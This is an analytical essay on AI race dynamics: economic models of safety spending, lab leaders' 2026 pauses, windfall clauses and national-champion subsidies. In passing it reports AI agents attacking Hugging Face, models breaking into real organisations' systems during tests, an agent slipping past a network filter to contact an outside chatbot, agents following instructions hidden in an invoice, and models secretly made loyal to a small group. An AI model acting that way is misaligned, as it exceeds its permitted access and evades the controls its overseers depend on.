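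The model probably also exaggerates the speed-up by assuming that labs care only about their value at the end of the takeoff period and ignore revenue along the way. When safety takes 25 percent of compute and capability research takes 75, no compute is left to serve customers. A real lab needs revenue to pay for its chips and would be unlikely to shut down its products to gain two months.

People may also respond to races differently from the calculating labs in a model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simplified race between human players who could develop AI safely or unsafely. Unsafe development paid more right away and brought faster progress, but it raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe option. If lab managers behave like this, safety research that helps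 every lab equally may not make labs race much faster, because it doesn't change who is behind. However, the players risked only their own winnings, while a lab's accident could harm everyone.

### When safety progress slows the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as researchers and institutions learn to handle more capable systems. If either firm goes above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm can race, or it can pace itself by staying level with the threshold.

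This model suits an outside fund better than Gan's, because the threshold rises without the firms' help. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain and racing harder. In the simplest version, the hazard λ is the same at any distance above the threshold, and safety progresses at a fraction g of full development speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing, and racing is no longer stable. Between those values, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

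Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the hazard is 0.45. If safety research moves at half of full speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is below both, so the firms race. If a large fund raises the research speed to 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the firms can pace themselves safely. A firm that keeps level with the threshold then gives up only a fifth of its top speed instead of half, so risking a disaster to go faster is no longer worthwhile.

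The two papers disagree because they describe different kinds of safety progress. In Gan's paper, safety research makes development less dangerous at any speed, so firms have less reason to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, progress raises the speed at which firms can develop without any danger, so they give up less speed by being careful. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a lower hazard above that speed favours racing. Research that only reduced this hazard would therefore encourage racing in their model too, as the second grant did in the two-team example.

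The same difference appears in a third model, from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which developers copy whichever strategy is most successful. In a short race, if skipping precautions makes a developer 50 percent faster, most developers skip them unless the chance of a setback is above about 78 percent. Research that lowered that chance from 85 to 70 percent would therefore lead careful developers to skip precautions. Research that cut the speed advantage from 50 to 20 percent would lower the threshold to about 72 percent, so developers facing a 75 percent chance of a setback would start taking precautions. These chances are far higher than most estimates for real AI projects, so the direction of the effect is more useful than the numbers.

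This gives funders a reason to prefer faster tests, cheaper safeguards and better ways to tell when a model is safe. Work that limits the damage from a careless release is harder to judge. It may save lives if labs would have been careless anyway, but it also gives them less reason to be careful.

The hopeful result may not hold if the hazard grows gradually as firms move further above the safety threshold. Racing can then remain stable however fast safety research advances, since each firm may race because it expects the other to. Secrecy makes this worse, because when firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing may then fail. They also assume that firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, but real labs often can't tell whether a model is safe even after testing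 it.

### When safety sells

All of these models assume that safety work slows a lab down, but it can also earn money where customers can recognise a safer product. Askell and colleagues add that a company known for accidents loses business or ends up in court. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years has the strongest reason to protect its reputation. Emery and colleagues cite another race model in which investing in either safety or research progress makes the other more worthwhile.

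A bank will not buy an AI agent to handle payments if the agent follows instructions hidden in an invoice. If grant-funded research fixes this flaw, the first lab to adopt the fix may win the bank's business. The lab may still use the extra revenue to speed up its research, but it has no reason to remove the fix.

Customers will pay much less to protect other people than to protect themselves. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Drivers care about their brakes because a failure could hurt them, but it could also kill a pedestrian who had no say in the purchase. Similarly, a bank will pay for an agent that protects its own accounts, but it has little reason to pay more for a model that can't help a stranger make a virus.

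## What the leaders of the labs want, and how far they can act on it

Where customers won't pay for safety, how much a lab spends on it depends on the lab's leaders. Leaders who spend too little may lack the money, or they may have it but fear that a rival will take the lead while they are being careful. Or they may want to be first for the fame, for the power, or because they believe the technology is safest in their hands.

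A grant helps only if a lab's leader would do more on safety but lacks the money. A leader who fears a rival needs some assurance that the rival will slow down too. A leader who wants to be first would keep racing even with that assurance, and only a law or a board could stop them. Most people have mixed motives and talk mainly about the flattering ones, so what the labs did when safety conflicted with their other goals is better evidence of their leaders' motives than what those leaders say.

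### OpenAI's promise of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Fortune reported that month, citing about six people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute and had repeatedly refused requests for more. Leike, who soon joined Anthropic, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

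If these reports are right, OpenAI had the chips and preferred to use them for something else. The promise was also getting easier to keep, because it covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Once the company had ten times as much, the promised amount would have been 2 percent of the total.

A donor could have bought the team its own chips, which would probably have let it do more research. But OpenAI's managers would have had the same reason to want those chips for products, so the donor would have needed a contract reserving them for safety work. Even then, the company would not have had to act on the team's findings.

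### Anthropic's conditional pledge

Anthropic's policies give clearer evidence of fear of losing the lead. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it writes for itself, committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In June Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown. It said it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company. Four days after the call, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web.

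A grant to Anthropic's safety team would leave rival labs just as close and just as hard to check. Money might help more if it paid for inspectors who could confirm that the other labs had slowed down.

### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work without waiting for the other labs. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task. The two-week pause covered training that prepares the newest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. These pauses probably didn't set OpenAI back much, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on September 3. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also added monitoring tools that pause a model automatically if staff can't resolve a safety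 alert within 30 minutes.

Anthropic's summer pause also came after its models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests that ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, gave safety tasks to the researchers who train new models, and stopped developing new product features. Each team had to meet security targets before it could return to its previous work. The 150 engineers were about 3 percent of Anthropic's staff.

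OpenAI's September pause was broader. After an agent in training slipped past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October and had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. Shelving the model probably hurt OpenAI more than the August pause did. In late October thezvi thought Anthropic clearly had the best model available and would keep that lead at least until OpenAI's next release.

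Anthropic may have given up the most in an earlier delay. It held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with guardrails against dangerous requests. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the wait had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If he is right, a leading lab gave up much of its lead for safety while competing with other labs. But this is Amodei's estimate of his own company's sacrifice.

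On November 30 Amodei announced the latest delay, which did not follow an incident. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

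Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 7 or 8 percent that morning, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason. Anthropic's October prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, and the company had released two new models on November 9. Any commercial cost will probably come in 2027, if rivals release something better while the postponed model is still in training. Tech Trenches complains that no outsider saw the original schedule, but it still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

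None of these pauses depended on a donor. Anthropic had plenty of cash but needed time and experienced staff, which its leaders could provide by reassigning people. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that in recent months the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and that over 100 more are to follow. If these are different people from the 150 product engineers, the total is more than 250, compared with about 600 technical safety jobs in the whole field in the 2025 count. Many of the people Anthropic moved will work on security rather than alignment, but a fund would struggle to hire that many experienced engineers so quickly.

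### What the leaders say and what they have promised

The leaders of most of the large American labs now say they favour a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that labs must improve their models more slowly, citing the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build better AI. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

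Employees of the labs had already signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios presented the letter as the companies joining forces, but added that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Such a letter can show a leader who is willing to slow down that some of the staff would accept it, but it doesn't commit the company to anything.

| Leader | Position in September 2026 | Commitment that went with it |
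|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Labs must slow down | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Agrees that "we need to pace the frontier" | The same kind of evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Supports Amodei's proposal | None reported |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | "Dario is right" | None reported |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Implied that the industry doesn't need to slow down | None, but Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns |

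Altman's words are from The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and Alberto reports Hassabis's support in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed all of Amodei's plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

These statements are a poor guide to what the companies did. Hassabis had backed the call to slow down, but Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown, but he had delayed one of his company's models.

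The commitment that Amodei and Altman share is about inspection rather than how fast they develop AI. Evaluators embedded in a lab would check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow. That could reduce the fear of losing the lead, because a lab is more likely to hold back if it can trust a report that its rivals are holding back too. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

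Amodei also says some useful forms of coordination between labs are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Leaders who all wanted to slow down might therefore need permission to do it together.

Anthropic made its first promise about speed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes future models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security research immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

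Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate. He supposes that once AI can improve itself, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach the level he worries about. Fourteen days per generation would add 12 weeks, and the waiting period Amodei wants from Congress would add between a year and a year and a half. Both figures assume that each lab would otherwise immediately use its new model to develop the next one.

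Amodei's second essay also gives motives other than fear of rivals. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that labs can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if every country and company paused at once. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support such a pause, and presumes that he would not.

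He also has a reason to want Anthropic to be ahead. He hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other labs copy its safety practices, and he says this works better for the leading company. That makes him harder to influence with money. If he thinks the world is safer when Anthropic leads, he may see a grant for safety research as useful and still refuse to fall behind.

### Who could stop a cautious leader

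A leader who wants to slow down may have to persuade investors, directors, suppliers and staff. At Anthropic, investors have little power to object. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's IPO filing creates five classes of common stock, with only one of them for sale. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express), a special share gives the seven founders a majority of the votes, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. Four founders can therefore outvote all the public shareholders.

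However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, has the power to choose most of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly but could elect directors who would. thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

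Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. It warns investors in the filing that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Firm control of a company doesn't make its leader cautious. Zuckerberg and Musk both have it, and neither has promised to slow down. If a leader wants to be first, strong voting control removes one of the few checks on them. Hassabis has less control, because he runs one part of Alphabet and would need its management to agree to a long delay.

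Anthropic's suppliers may limit it more than its shareholders do. It has agreed to buy about $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those agreements. Spread evenly, the payments would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so the payments would take up at least two thirds of its revenue if sales stopped growing. Its growth depends on new models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue in one recent quarter.

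These contracts still leave room for a pause of several months. Including the money from its flotation, Anthropic has around $210 billion, which would pay its cloud bills for more than three years if it had no revenue and no other costs. A pause of several years would be much harder to survive, especially if customers moved to a rival in the first few months.

OpenAI's structure also looks protective on paper. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the company has been a public benefit corporation too. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now appoints its directors, and a safety committee can stop a model's release. OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak, so public investors can't yet react each time it delays a model.

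But formal powers failed at OpenAI once before. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, whose directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, fired Altman as chief executive. He was back in the job five days later. TIME attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who owned valuable shares in the company. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had accused Altman of not being candid, rather than of moving too fast, so this didn't directly test whether a board can slow a lab down. But it suggests that a board has little power if nearly everyone who can build the models is willing to leave.

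Staff can also push in the other direction. Leike, an experienced safety researcher, left OpenAI for a competitor. Amodei says that thousands of candidates have come to Anthropic, many because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. thezvi likes the method but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. Still, the shortage of experienced researchers gives them some influence over what labs do, and a fund that trained more researchers might reduce that influence.

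### Promising the winnings away

If leaders race because the winner gets rich, they could agree in advance to give much of the wealth away. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in 2020 as a windfall clause, a company's commitment to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

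In that model, when two teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake.

A windfall clause makes losing less painful for the runner-up, because much of the winner's profit goes to causes that the runner-up also values. In the model, the clause lowers the enmity between the teams from e to

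e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

where τ (tau) is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. The letter d measures how much a team minds the prize going to charity, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The leader's safety level is its lead divided by this new enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If d is 0.4, so that a dollar given away is worth 60 cents to the team that earned it, the results are:

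| Share of the prize given away (percent) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster (percent) | Expected value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 70 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.345 | 65.5 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 52 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 1 | 0 | 0.68 |

The leader gains by giving away 80 percent of the prize because it is then sure to enjoy the remaining 20 percent, when it would otherwise probably destroy the whole prize. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, for example when it has more competitors. In their version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives up its profits while a rival keeps everything. They concede that a winner might become powerful enough to break the agreement and obstruct the courts.

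The model also assumes that the winner can give away part of the prize. The winner can give away profits, but not fame or the satisfaction of getting there first. If money is only a quarter of what the leaders want, giving away 80 percent of the money gives away 20 percent of the whole prize and lowers the chance of disaster only from 70 to 65.5 percent.

Anthropic's charitable promises are the closest real example, though the founders can revoke theirs and no rival has to match them. The founders pledged 80 percent of their stock, which should have made them much more willing to fall behind if personal wealth were their main reason for racing. But the prospectus Anthropic filed after the pledge lists losing to rivals as a risk.

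## Subsidising one developer and national champions

Outside money can change which lab is ahead, though it can't easily change what a lab's leaders want. A funder that backs one trusted developer hopes the developer will use some of its lead for testing, as Anthropic did at its own expense when it held back Mythos.

A national champion, the company that a government favours in this way, remains private, and its managers still decide what to train and when to release it. A nationalised lab belongs to the state, and in a single public project the state gathers a country's AI development into one organisation. Backing a champion is harder to distinguish from ordinary procurement, because both can involve paying a company billions of dollars. A defence ministry is an ordinary customer if it buys the best model on offer and would switch suppliers for a better one. It is backing a champion if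 it keeps buying from the same lab after a rival has produced something better, so that the lab can stay at the frontier.

### Cheaper compute for everyone

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, treat a subsidy as a cut in the price of compute. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning the race, and safety:

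p = Bx^β

s = Ay^α / p^θ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Performance |
| s | Odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster (odds of 9 mean a 90 percent chance) |
| x, y | Compute spent on performance and on safety |
| A, B | How productive the developer is at safety and at performance |
| α, β | How quickly safety and performance grow with compute (at 0.5, four times the compute doubles the result) |
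| θ (theta) | How much harder a more capable model is to make safe (at 1, doubling performance halves the odds) |

A developer's chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets it and every developer suffers a loss. Any developer can cause the disaster in the main version of the model, while only the winner can in another version.

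Suppose compute becomes cheaper for two identical developers, so that each buys twice as much and divides it as before. If α and β are both 0.5, performance rises by a factor of 1.41, and so does the safety work. But the better model is also harder to make safe, by a factor of 1.41^θ. If each developer started with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, the results would be:

| Case | Change in each developer's odds | Each developer's chance of avoiding a disaster (percent) | Chance that at least one causes a disaster (percent) |
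|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | none | 90.0 | 19.0 |
| After, θ = 0.5 | × 1.19 | 91.5 | 16.4 |
| After, θ = 2 | × 0.71 | 86.4 | 25.3 |

Cheaper compute for everyone lowers safety whenever θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition holds when developers can also change how they divide their compute.

So a general compute subsidy helps if safety can easily keep pace with performance, and does harm if it can't. Funders don't know which is true, because researchers have studied how safety improves with compute much less than how performance does. Jensen and colleagues cite one hopeful finding, by Anthropic researchers in 2022, that helpful and harmless language models improved with size in similar ways. But those models were far less capable than today's, and being harmless in a conversation is much easier than staying under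 control while running a company's computers.

### A small subsidy and an overwhelming one

When only one developer gets the discount, a small discount makes a disaster more likely unless θ is low. But as that developer's price approaches zero, the chance of a safe outcome rises towards 100 percent.

In the contest, the further ahead a developer is, the less it gains from improving. When two developers are level, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and one that improves its performance by 10 percent gains 2.4 percentage points. With nine times its rival's performance, a developer has a 90 percent chance, and the same improvement adds only 0.8 points. At 99 times, it adds less than 0.1 points. A developer that far ahead has almost no reason to go faster and can use its subsidised compute for safety. A small subsidy leaves the race close and gives one developer more compute to race with.

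An overwhelming lead would be very expensive. With β at 0.5, nine times the performance takes 81 times the compute. The hypothetical fund's $50 billion a year would roughly double OpenAI's compute spending for 2026. Doubling a lab's compute spending would raise its chance of beating an equally matched rival from 50 to 59 percent, if the rival's spending didn't change. If all $50 billion went to research, on top of the $9 billion that Epoch AI projected OpenAI would spend on research compute in 2025, the chance would be about 72 percent. Performance may respond more strongly to compute. If it grew in proportion (β = 1), the chances would be 67 and 87 percent.

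A rival with even a 13 percent chance of winning a prize this large would probably keep competing. A fund far larger than all current safety spending could therefore be too small for this strategy, and might even fall in the range where a subsidy does harm.

The promise of near-perfect safety also depends on developers wanting only to win. Jensen and colleagues concede that it fails if developers value more capable AI for its own sake. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases has a reason to hurry even without a rival, and several lab leaders talk about AI this way.

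### Which developer to back

Jensen and colleagues also ask which of two developers should get a subsidy too small to end the race. In their examples, the subsidised developer pays half the price its rival pays.

Whether it is best to subsidise the stronger developer, the one that is better at producing performance and so closest to a safe lead, depends on θ. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but helping the stronger one pushes the weaker one to cut corners to keep up, so it is better to help the weaker one. When θ is higher, neither wants to spend much on safety, and helping the stronger one is better because a bigger lead takes some pressure off it. At very high values, giving no subsidy is best. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the stronger developer is the better choice in almost every case, because the loser's actions matter less.

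The model gives only limited support for subsidising the more cautious developer. Suppose one developer thinks safety is hard to achieve and the other thinks it is easy. If they disagree strongly enough, and only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the one that thinks safety is hard. If they disagree only somewhat, it can be better to subsidise the one that thinks it is easy. If any developer can cause a disaster, even a very large disagreement doesn't guarantee that the cautious one is the right choice.

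A developer might also be cautious because it expects to lose more in a disaster. In the model, it is then often better to subsidise its reckless rival, because the cautious developer won't cut safety much even when it is behind. A subsidy that puts the reckless developer ahead gives it less reason to cut safety.

This result is a problem for funders who hope to support the more responsible lab. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, and both kept releasing more capable models. A funder may still believe that one is more careful than the other, but the difference is probably too small for the model's clearest case to apply.

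In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players took more risks when they fell behind. This gives some support to the worry about rivals, though the finding came from exploratory analysis, not a pre-planned test.

Others might copy the favoured lab instead. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulate networks of 100 to 1,024 developers that imitate their more successful neighbours. When a few developers have many more connections than the rest, unsafe development becomes less common in nearly all the cases they try. They suggest that regulators could influence everyone by intervening with those few. This finding is hard to apply to a frontier with only a handful of labs, and it supports paying an influential lab to behave safely, which is different from paying it to win.

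Jensen and colleagues had a computer solve the model for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tested, without proving it mathematically.

### Competitors who aren't there yet

The model also assumes a fixed number of developers. No company can enter the race after seeing the size of the prize, and a developer with no hope of winning can't close down. The strategy would work better if the champion's defeated rivals could close, because they would stop adding to the danger. But allowing new companies to enter would weaken it, because the funder would have to keep the champion ahead of them too.

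The OECD counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Most are far behind the frontier, but they may not stay that way. The Austrian institute oiip says that open-source models, which anyone can download, consistently come close to the best performance within months. An 81-fold advantage in compute would be worth less if a follower could copy much of the result.

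A government can do more about entry at home than abroad. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, measures concentration with an index that reaches 10,000 when one producer accounts for everything. The index was about 490 for organisations producing frontier models in 2025, equivalent to roughly 20 developers of equal size. It was about 5,539 for their home countries in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries of equal size, though this figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released by July. If Washington made one American lab dominant, it would remove most of the domestic competition but very little of the competition from China.

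### What governments support now

The US government has become a large investor in private companies, but it spreads its money across many of them. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals, totalling about $30 billion, for shares or rights that may become shares since President Trump's second term began. In the largest, the government bought 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the others are in chips, minerals and quantum computing.

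The US government may take stakes in AI labs next. When TIME asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) had relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman was proposing that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to US sovereign funds. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking this autumn, its 5 percent would be worth $70 billion. Altman's proposal would make the government a part-owner of all these companies, with a financial reason to want them to grow, but it would not subsidise any of them, since they would be giving the shares away.

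Government contracts have also gone to several labs. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Chatham House reports that labs seeking defence work present themselves as supporting the US government's objectives. Doing so may help them win favours later, but the Pentagon did not single out a national champion by awarding four similar contracts.

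Most of the money announced for the Genesis Mission comes from companies rather than the government. Trump launched this programme in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, and the Energy Department runs it. By July 2026 its partners had committed more than $800 million, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). In October, a Russian-language report said that OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD were putting in more than $1 billion together and that the government would add about $100 million (*OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа*, 2026). Labs presumably expect something in return, such as scientific data, future customers or goodwill in Washington.

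The department has agreements with 24 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said of these partnerships that "we don't go through a long process" (GovCIO Media, 2026). This speed helps get computers running, but it leaves less time to negotiate safety terms and gives competitors fewer chances to object.

The best-known proposal for a concentrated national effort came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 report called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Despite the comparison with the wartime atomic bomb project, the commission wanted to fund leading AI, cloud and data centre companies through long contracts, which would create a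 group of champions rather than a state laboratory. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a president who wanted a single project might be able to compel companies to take part under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the interests of national defence.

China's choice of national champions in AI did not stop newcomers from competing. In 2017 its science ministry assigned Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek each a field of AI to lead, such as self-driving cars for Baidu. DeepSeek, which became the best-known Chinese lab abroad, was not on the list because a hedge fund started it six years later. In July 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese open-weight models attracted about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many developers' models.

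European governments have less money for this, and Europe has no leading lab. France's public investment bank has invested in Mistral, Europe's most prominent developer. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, roughly what Meta spends on equipment in two months. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, this support is a modest subsidy to developers that start out behind. The usual argument for it is independence from American suppliers rather than safety. oiip doubts that a country needs its own frontier developer to get AI good enough for its strategic needs.

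### Paying for safety along with the compute

A subsidy with safety conditions could avoid the worst results in Jensen and colleagues' model, where the favoured developer uses the compute however it likes. They suggest future research on contracts in which a developer promises a certain level of safety in return for a discount. For example, a government could pay for $10 billion of compute in quarterly instalments and stop paying if the developer released a model before outside testers had finished testing it.

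Government chips provided for safety work can crowd out a lab's own safety spending, because the lab can move its own chips to capability research. To detect this, the government would have to inspect all of the lab's compute, not only the part it paid for. Otherwise the lab could break its promise, as OpenAI reportedly did when it never delivered the compute it had promised its Superalignment team.

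American support has so far come with little government control. The government got no board seat when it bought its Intel shares. Gan points out that the White House Accord sets no penalties. A computing network linked to the Genesis Mission will offer government agencies confidential tests of AI models, so that developers can't train for the answers. But *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* reports that the labs will still decide whether to deploy the models.

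The government has a stronger tool. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the US government took what The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026) calls a "golden share", which typically lets a government veto certain decisions. A golden share in an AI lab could let the government block the release of models that fail a safety test, but an administration that refuses to slow AI down might not use that veto.

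### The case for fewer racers

The strongest economic argument for concentrating development is that having fewer competitors can reduce risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed and less into safety, so very capable AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Risk is also lower with two labs than with three in Gan's model. In the account by UChicago Harris, Wioletta Dziuda, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, suggests that governments could "limit the number of competitors and then offer support", so that the remaining firms have the resources for both safety and progress.

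A subsidy alone doesn't remove any competitors, and if it attracts new ones it makes the problem worse. To get from three labs to two, a government would have to allow or force a merger, or deny a lab something essential, such as chips. Competition authorities normally exist to prevent this kind of consolidation.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in adding a cautious public competitor. A government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. This is compatible with the case for consolidation, because how fast the newcomer races matters as well as the number of racers. The project would probably need to be close to the frontier, because private labs have little reason to react to a competitor that can't win. A government would then have to match the labs' spending and pay for staff they also want, while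 resisting the temptation to use its new lab to get ahead.

Fewer developers would also be easier to oversee. CAISI, with a budget of about $15 million, could examine one lab much more thoroughly than five. A government that pays for a lab's compute has leverage that an ordinary regulator lacks, since it can withhold the next payment.

Some of these advantages may be weaker than they seem. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, considers merging all Western development into one project. That would end racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. It would also end some useful competition, in which labs scrutinise each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Regulation might reduce racing without a merger, so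 a single project should be compared with several well-regulated labs rather than with unregulated competition.

The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection against theft. But it would be a more attractive target, and if it grew large, it might have as many buildings and employees to protect as the separate labs had. A government could also provide strong security to several labs or require them to have it.

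Pooling compute might give the West a longer lead and more time to be careful, or it might prompt China to pool its own compute and go faster.

### Concentrated power and captured regulators

Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate political power. The project would control the most capable AI systems, with no equally capable competitor to check it. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice if somebody had trained its models to be secretly loyal to a small group. The rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, because a project without competitors has less reason to sell its best models. The project would also work closely with a government headed by one president, which would raise the risk that a few people could use AI to seize permanent control.

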